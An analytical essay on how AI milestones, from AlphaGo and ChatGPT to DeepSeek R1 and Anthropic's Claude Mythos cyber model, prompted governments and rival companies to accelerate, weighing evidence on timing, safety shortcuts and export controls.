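These were steep targets. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) used a market research firm's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. From that level, it would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the drafters themselves might call the targets educated guesses rather than precise forecasts.

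### The evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan

The most direct evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz reported at the time that they had told The New York Times the Go defeats played a part in the plan. In Ding's account of the same Times article, they called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had shocked the United States into expanding its space programme.

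The professors were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how closely they were involved in the drafting or whether they stood to gain from a sense of emergency.

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, used the same comparison in his book *AI Superpowers*. In an extract published by the Asia Society, he wrote that the people around him in Zhongguancun, the technology district where his fund has its offices, saw AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration". His account is good evidence of the mood among entrepreneurs and investors, but much weaker evidence of what motivated the State Council.

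The military evidence is more specific. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, collected writings by Chinese strategists about AI. One of her sources, which Ding also cites, summarises a workshop on what AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol meant for military command and decision-making. The workshop took place in April 2016, a month after the match in Seoul, and included thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Kania told a US congressional commission that the Chinese military expected AI to change the character of warfare fundamentally.

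These writings show that the match impressed military thinkers, who had a natural interest in a program that could beat people at a strategy game. They do not show that those thinkers started the plan, which was mostly about the economy. The armed forces did have a say in carrying it out through three military organisations in the office that coordinated the work, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). But Chinese military planners had already begun to put more money into AI after the US Defense Department announced the "Third Offset" in 2014, a strategy to keep the American military ahead through new technology.

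Public interest in AI also rose sharply. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest jump of 2016 just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This interest gave politicians an audience for an AI plan, whoever had first proposed it.

### The evidence for other causes

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have prompted the plan. It ended on 27 May 2017, and the State Council completed the plan six weeks later, which is very little time to draft a national strategy to 2030 and get it through the Chinese bureaucracy. If a match did prompt the plan, it must have been the one in Seoul. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* nevertheless describes Ke Jie's defeat as the moment that spurred China into a state-led effort.

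AI was part of Chinese industrial policy before the AlphaGo match in Seoul. The Internet Plus plan of July 2015, meant to bring the internet into traditional industries, called for AI services and strong AI companies. In May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, four agencies issued a three-year plan devoted to Internet Plus and AI. It aimed to create a market of about 100 billion yuan according to 공, or "hundreds of billions" according to Ding. Market size is not the same measure as the core industry's output, which the 2017 plan used, but the goal shows that officials were thinking on a similar scale a year earlier. The match may have hurried the release of the May 2016 plan, but the plan extended a policy that predated the match.

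A list of large state research programmes gives a better idea of how officials ranked AI. In July 2016 the Chinese government named fifteen "megaprojects" for 2030, including quantum communication and brain science but not AI. It added AI in February 2017, after a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. If Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 had made officials rethink their strategy at once, AI should have been on the original list. Its omission suggests that they were slower to act than the professors implied, though it does not prove that they were unimpressed, since they may have settled the list before the match.

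In October 2016, the White House began publishing a series of three reports on AI, including a federal research strategy. Chinese searches for AI jumped again, and analysts including Kania later noticed similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan. The plan's opening chapter warns that the major developed countries are publishing AI strategies and competing for talent and technical standards, and it names the Internet Plus AI programme as part of the foundation China had already laid. The chapter doesn't mention AlphaGo, but this is weak evidence that AlphaGo had no influence, because the Chinese government had just stopped broadcasters from showing Ke Jie's defeat and was unlikely to cite it as an inspiration. The references to foreign strategies are more informative because they show which rivals the drafters wanted readers to think about.

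The plan also had domestic causes. Creemers, one of its translators, saw it as a product of China's central planning tradition. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), he pointed to problems that officials hoped AI would ease, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Triolo and Webster argued in the same work that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and had pushed the plan partly to stay relevant. Ding saw a sign of rivalry between agencies in the documents. The 2016 plan had shared responsibility among four agencies, but the 2017 plan put the coordinating office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three.

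The Chinese technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily in AI before any of these plans appeared, and New America describes the government as taking advantage of a trend that the private sector had started. In late 2017, officials assigned projects to a "national team" of these three companies and the speech recognition firm iFlytek, but all of the projects already existed.

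### How much AlphaGo explains

AlphaGo probably affected the timing of China's plan more than its size or wording. Lee Sedol's defeat made senior officials, generals and investors want to discuss AI, which very probably helped the people who were trying to turn scattered programmes into a national strategy. Without it, they might have needed another year. But China would very likely have produced such a strategy anyway, because its companies were growing fast, its planners had had AI on their agenda since 2015, and the United States had given them an official example to respond to.

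The ambitions of Chinese industrial policy explain the scale of the targets better than AlphaGo does. AlphaGo showed that a machine could master a hard game, but it gave planners no reason to choose 150 billion yuan or 2020. AlphaGo had the least influence on the wording, which draws on older Chinese programmes and probably on the American reports.

AlphaGo still proved that a computer could win at Go, and people who had expected that to take another decade now had reason to think that other distant goals might be closer too. The effect on AI officials was similar to Hiroshima's effect on Stalin, but weaker. No order like the Soviet decree followed, and the expected benefits were largely economic.

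### Whose interests the reaction harmed

DeepMind had wanted to test its program and learn about Go, and it did both, so neither plan was counterproductive by its stated aims. Only one reaction clearly worked against DeepMind's aims, and it was minor. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S*, China blocked live coverage of the Ke Jie match, which the Chinese government had helped to organise. Ding suggests that officials feared for national pride. The block kept many Chinese fans from watching an event that DeepMind had brought to China to celebrate the game.

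Google may have lost commercially, because AlphaGo had shown the value of research that competitors could now get public money to copy. In February 2017 the Chinese government said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory run by Baidu, one of Google's rivals. Quartz wrote that the laboratory was clearly modelled on DeepMind. DeepMind had little reason to object to some of this, since it published its methods and hoped that others would use them.

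The US government had more to lose, because it wanted to keep the American lead. Axios presented the Chinese plan as a declaration of war over AI, and reported American worries that China would far outspend the United States while the Trump administration was trying to cut science budgets. Some Americans were already calling for tighter reviews of Chinese investment in AI start-ups. Creemers thought it was a mistake to read the plan as a bid for world domination, because Chinese planners were mainly concerned with their own country's problems. Kania, writing alongside him, thought China might overtake the United States. Both readings were reasonable, which makes a security dilemma hard to escape. Chinese planners had treated American research reports as moves in a competition, and Americans then treated the Chinese plan the same way.

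The plan was a partial setback for people who feared a careless race. It called AI a new focus of international competition and sought a first-mover advantage. But it also called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and set a goal of initial laws, ethical rules and safety assessments by 2025. Triolo and Webster considered this unusually foresighted. The Chinese citizens whom the state wanted to monitor had more reason to object, because the plan said AI would be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability, and the police were already using facial recognition to find dissidents as well as criminals.

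### What became of the targets

China appears to have met its financial targets for both 2020 and 2025. In July 2023 the industry ministry put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan, more than the 2025 target. Such totals depend heavily on which companies officials count, and Ding had warned that the line between core and related industries was fuzzy.

The technical targets were too vague to judge clearly whether China met them. Chinese companies did join or approach the leaders in several fields, and DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 showed how close they had come in language models. China remained weak in advanced chips, which the drafters had listed among its weaknesses in 2017. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, the Chinese government has pushed harder for domestic chip production since the United States restricted exports.

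## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1: releases that hurried rival companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two weeks Google executives had met to review their own AI products. The Chinese government had reacted much more slowly to AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, publishing its AI plan sixteen months after the match.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building it first.

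### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT as a minor release. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they called it a "research preview" and wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said they had not wanted to oversell it. According to Business Insider, co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that the team expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, a more powerful model.

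Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board had learned about it from Twitter.

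The staff gave these accounts afterwards, but OpenAI would probably have told its board about the release if it had expected a sensation. Its business customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, so the staff had some reason to think the release would teach rivals little. They underestimated how much difference a free and simple chat page would make to people who had never used a language model.

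According to Willison, The New York Times reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. If so, OpenAI was already racing its rivals when ChatGPT prompted Google to respond.

### Google's code red

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives, met less than two weeks after the launch, according to slides described in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. That December, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, held several meetings with executives. They approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine.

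In the same month, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai changed what many groups were working on, and the company reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase himself, but he did not deny that someone had.

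By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported that every Google service with over a billion users would get generative AI within months.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Fortune (2023) called it a response to the disruptive threat. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. On 20 April it said it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would significantly speed up Google's progress.

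### What Google already had

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, and let some members of the public try a limited version in August 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article. Employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search.

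Some of the 20 products also predated the alarm. When the executives met in December, they reviewed an image editor and other tools that Google already expected to show in May. Google responded to ChatGPT by giving these projects more staff and a firmer deadline.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Pichai said in the autumn of 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai has an interest in making Google look close behind, but Google already had a working chatbot and was testing it with the public, so ChatGPT probably brought Bard forward by months rather than years. ChatGPT had a larger effect on Google's priorities, because it turned one of several research projects into the main concern of the chief executive and both founders.

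Caution was only one reason Google had moved slowly. Search and other ads brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team until the company dismissed her, told The Washington Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave Google that reason by threatening its core business.

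### Did Google cut its safety work short?

Google's slides described a review process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Teams developing AI would conduct some reviews themselves, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the chatbot in search, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google found in its own analysis that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual or violent content.

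There is also some evidence of what Google did, beyond the plans in the slides. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. She replied that senior executives had made the decision, and Google described the launch as an experiment with safeguards.

Pichai's later remarks make it plausible that Google took more risk. According to NDTV, he said that releasing Google's chatbot when ChatGPT came out would have carried "a lot of risk". According to PPC Land, he said that the internal version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic". Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Its engineers may have fixed much of the problem by then, but the slides and the Bloomberg report suggest that Google also lowered its standards.

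The change may have been smaller than it looks. Gebru said people who warned about harm had never had much power at Google: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Google's spokesperson said the company was still testing its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe.

Meta faced similar pressure. It had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". After ChatGPT's success, some employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products. A Meta research director replied that the company wanted efficient reviews but that its priority was making the right decisions. The memos do not show that Meta weakened its reviews.

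### Anthropic's delay and *Decoding Intentions*

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

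Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared the two companies in *Decoding Intentions*, a study that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. It is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it does not keep its word. The study describes four kinds:

- tying hands, such as a public promise to test AI models;
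- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, such as building a large testing facility;
- installment costs, which it pays over time, such as continued inspections;
- reducible costs, which it pays early but may recover, such as research into models that are easier to understand.

The study classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. It argued that by waiting for another company to release a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. OpenAI had also sent a signal in March 2023 by publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks, but the study concluded that ChatGPT's success had overshadowed it.

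The study described ChatGPT as a relatively inconspicuous preview that had an effect OpenAI did not intend. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* wrongly says that the study accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype.

Anthropic's delay is good evidence of restraint only if Claude was ready for release, since a company with an unfinished product also has reason to say it is delaying on principle. In Anthropic's favour, it gave a similar explanation in March 2023, well before the study praised it. But its restraint did not prevent the race, because it could not stop competitors from releasing their own products. OpenAI's reported fear of being upstaged suggests that it acted partly because it expected rivals to launch.

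The study also caused a dispute inside OpenAI, because Toner was on its board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in an email that the paper was damaging at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added, according to Futurism. The New Yorker reported that he then spoke to directors one by one about replacing her, and that they concluded he had misrepresented their views to each other. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

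The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. She said the dispute reached a crisis after the paper, but that directors had distrusted Altman for years, according to Fortune (2024). The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext in a fight over control of the board. Toner's account of years of distrust also suggests the paper was not the main cause.

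### OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4

OpenAI had tried to predict how rivals would react to GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly discusses "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. The company gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

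It also recruited forecasters, whom it judged by their record in forecasting competitions. OpenAI asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The possible changes included the date, the publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including:

- waiting another six months;
- publicising GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3, its 2020 model.

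OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on the day it announced the model, rather than waiting another six months. The launch was also fairly public. Brockman demonstrated the model to developers in a live broadcast, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing was already running on it.

The passage does not give OpenAI's reason for deciding against the delay. It also omits the forecasters' numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a large or small effect. If they expected a small one, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the delay was not worth six months of lost revenue and public use.

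OpenAI would probably still have been first if it had waited until September 2023 to release GPT-4, because Google and Anthropic released models that roughly matched it only in February and March 2024. But OpenAI could not have known that in March 2023, when Google had just put its whole company on alert.

OpenAI said it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch can be of limited use in keeping rivals from rushing, particularly when the product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious example, since OpenAI barely advertised it and users spread the news themselves. Delaying a release avoids this problem unless the product leaks, because rivals and the public cannot react to a product they have not seen.

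A separate evaluation of international effects concluded that GPT-4 would most probably affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, the unwritten knowledge scientists share, and existing export control agreements. Demand for local chatbots did grow, especially in China, where OpenAI did not offer its services. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4 came out, but it had announced the product in February, so it was more likely responding to ChatGPT.

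Although OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental, they produced usable advice before the launch, which is rare among the cases since 1945. The Franck committee had also predicted a race and recommended a different way of revealing the technology, but it was advising a government it did not control, whereas OpenAI had commissioned its advice and could have followed it.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training data out of its report, citing both competition and safety. But anyone who tried the product could see what it did, which showed other laboratories that such a system was possible and gave them a standard to aim for.

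### The case for early release

Many people think the public benefited from seeing the technology early. The computer scientist Dallas Card, in *ChatGPT Dominance*, wrote that researchers had already been through the shock with GPT-3 or earlier, and that it was "clearly a good thing" for the public to catch up. Others in the field argue that developers should fix predictable problems and then release a test version, because only public use will reveal the real harms.

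GPT-4 provides some evidence that public use of a model can help make later models more accurate. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. On the company's internal tests, it scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements in general, and 29 points higher when it had to rely on a given text. But GPT-4 was also a more capable model, and the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from public use.

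The releases also got lawmakers' attention. The US Senate questioned Altman in May 2023, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. The European Union had started writing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. On 6 December 2022, only days after ChatGPT's release, its member governments approved a draft that included some of these rules. In 2023 the European Parliament added more specific duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and ChatGPT very probably helped to win support for them.

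Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood their uses and misuses. A company could instead show regulators its models privately, or let the public try a restricted version. Google had done the latter with LaMDA, and few legislators responded. A free product used by millions evidently got much more of their attention, but its wide use also alarmed competitors.

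Whether the reaction to ChatGPT was counterproductive depends on which of OpenAI's aims it is judged against. OpenAI wanted feedback and got far more than it expected. It also wanted to avoid a race that would leave too little time for safety, and Google's faster reviews worked against that. OpenAI treated acceleration as a present risk in its GPT-4 report, though one could argue that a chatbot race in 2023 did not yet matter, because OpenAI's charter was about the late stages of development.

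### DeepSeek R1

Two years later, OpenAI itself came under pressure. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download it. It appeared to match OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million, and Washington reacted with "a mixture of alarm and confusion", according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. That figure covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek had built R1, and left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. The chipmaker Nvidia still lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

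Altman wrote on X that day that R1 was impressive and that a new competitor was invigorating. He added, "we will pull up some releases". Some of what companies did in the following weeks had been planned before R1 came out.

| Step in early 2025 | What was already under way |
|---|---|
| 24 January: Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion this year | In October 2024 Meta had forecast significant growth in this spending |
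| 31 January: OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model | In December OpenAI had promised it for about the end of January |
| 6 February: OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | OpenAI had kept most of its models' reasoning hidden |

The release of o3-mini is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI carried out Altman's promise. The change of 6 February is better evidence of R1's influence, since R1 showed its reasoning in full and Altman credited it with changing OpenAI's mind. He also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, its first open language models since 2019.

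The Information reported that managers at Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. If so, R1 changed staffing at Meta, though probably only temporarily. R1 is unlikely to have determined Meta's budget, which Mark Zuckerberg announced four days after the release, before the stock market had reacted. On 29 January he said it was too early to know what R1 meant for infrastructure spending.

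There is some evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety work that spring. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The same month it revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both are signs of racing, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were also releasing models at the time, and nobody has shown that R1 was responsible.

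Google's release of Gemini 3 caused the next alarm. Two weeks later, in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Goldman reported. He moved staff and money to ChatGPT, delayed other projects, including advertising, and promised a new reasoning model within a week. A model that close to release must have been nearly finished, so the alarm can have changed its launch date only slightly.

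DeepSeek had said that it published R1 to support the research community, so competitors who copied its methods did not undermine that aim. But the United States could have hurt DeepSeek by responding with tighter export controls on chips.

### The argument over chips

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some critics took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to develop more efficient methods. Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, replied that efficient methods make every chip more valuable, and that China would benefit even more from large numbers of them.

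R1 was a poor test of the chip export controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States didn't ban their sale to China until October 2023, so companies had a year to buy them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. This supports the view that the controls were slowing it down, although he had reason to want them lifted.

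In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China after the 2023 ban. R1 probably strengthened the case for this, but officials in the previous administration had already considered it. In July the government agreed to let sales resume, so any tightening R1 helped cause was brief.

The debate later turned to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that distillation helps China to be "an even faster follower" and calls it a strategic vulnerability for the United States. If that is right, releasing a model shows rivals that such a model can be built and also gives them answers to train on. Chip controls can limit how much of this material rivals can process, but only limits on access to the model can stop them from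 collecting it.

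## Claude Mythos and Fable: a warning, rival models and an export ban

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Other AI companies learned that such a model existed, but most could not use it or train their own models on its answers.

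In June Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Three days later, after researchers reported a way around some of the safeguards, the US government barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone.

### The warning in April

The programme for sharing Mythos Preview had eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

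Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some who cared less about safety, to have such models soon. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then. It hoped eventually to make models this capable safe enough for general use. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave details only of flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that lets Anthropic prove later that it had them without revealing them now. Glasswing was meant to get the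 full results to the people who needed them. American advisers had wanted something similar for the bird flu papers, but nobody had found a way to do it.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the announcement. It planned to charge participants once their free credits ran out, and by June it had filed confidentially to go public. In an article translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a writer for the Chinese technology outlet Founder Park compared the arrangement to collecting protection money.

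But independent tests supported Anthropic's main claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No one was defending the simulated network, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

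The research group Epoch AI compared the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a large advance in building exploits, the programs that use a known flaw to attack, but was less sure of an advance in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Security specialists already knew from earlier models that AI could find flaws, and in April they learned how well it could turn them into working attacks.

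### The reaction in China

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Glasswing completely excluded Chinese companies. In the analysis ChinaTalk translated, they pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could fix their systems with the model's help, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves.

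This was a reasonable worry, though Glasswing could also help Chinese users. When developers repair open-source software, anyone can install the new version. But attackers can use the repair to find the original flaw, so organisations that are slow to update may be worse off.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He also thought the United States had been "astute" to set up Glasswing. In June his company presented an AI tool called Tulongfeng, which it said had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of them confirmed by Chinese authorities. According to Quartz (2026), Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, but said 360 made up for this with its own security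 data and expertise.

360 did not start from nothing in April, although Zhou's comparison with nuclear weapons makes this look like the Soviet response to Hiroshima. On 24 April, 17 days after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) described a Swiss researcher's review of 360's recent statements. The company already called AI "the core engine of vulnerability discovery", and it is unlikely to have reached that point in 17 days. Mythos probably gave 360 a better sales pitch, and perhaps a reason to hurry, for work it was already doing. Zhou sells security products, so he also had a commercial reason to sound alarmed.

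Chinese models were catching up in any case. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, models that anyone can download had been 6 to 10 months behind. The narrowing gap is poor evidence of a reaction to Mythos, because GLM-5.2 came out only two months after the announcement and matched models older than Mythos.

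Withholding the model may even have slowed Chinese developers. The Founder Park article warned that if leading companies stopped offering their best models, companies behind them could no longer distil those models or even learn how they solved problems.

### White House resistance

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos so that more defenders could use it, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. White House officials opposed this because of security concerns and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

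The security objection had some merit, since every new organisation with access gives attackers another target to infiltrate. But it worked against Glasswing's purpose of getting the model to defenders quickly. The objection did not prevail for long, and after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Officials might therefore have resisted Anthropic's plans even if Mythos had worried them less.

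The warning probably also helped produce a more useful response. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing advanced models, and a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Anthropic said it had worked with officials on this approach for ten weeks by the end of June, which means the work began about two weeks after the announcement.

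### Did the announcement speed OpenAI up?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills.

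The announcement cannot have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.5. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 March that the company had completed initial development of a model codenamed Spud. Axios identifies Spud as GPT-5.5. Much of the work was done before the announcement, as with Google's response to ChatGPT.

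The announcement could still have changed the release date. OpenAI had a month for further training and safety testing between 24 March and 23 April, and it might have cut that work short after 7 April, though the dates alone are not enough to tell.

The AISI scores are also weaker evidence of which model was ahead than they appear. Suppose both models really had a one in four chance of completing the attack on each attempt. If each made ten attempts, their totals would still differ about 79 per cent of the time. A result of 3 against 2 is therefore no evidence that Mythos was better, and only weak evidence that the two were equally good.

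AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

Epoch AI says that Glasswing members had the stronger version of Mythos Preview. Epoch combined about fifteen tests and estimated that this version was 7 months ahead of the previous trend in AI hacking skills, while GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but the estimate draws on much more evidence than ten runs of one simulation. GPT-5.5 was thus about level with the early version of Mythos Preview and probably a few months behind the one defenders were using.

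OpenAI narrowed the gap further in June with an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. It scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score, so the test may no longer show which is better.

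By then OpenAI was offering models with fewer restrictions to vetted defenders and helping federal agencies and allied governments sign up. The announcement is more likely to have affected this programme than to have affected GPT-5.5's abilities, because a company can change who gets a model much faster than it can train one. If so, the reaction served Anthropic's aim, since more defenders got good tools.

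### How many flaws did defenders fix?

By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 possible serious flaws. Checks had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, but developers had patched only 97, according to The Next Web.

It is harder to tell how many repairs followed. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws after five months and wrote that it still covered only a small fraction of the findings. VulnCheck also found many discrepancies in the data, though it considers AI tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

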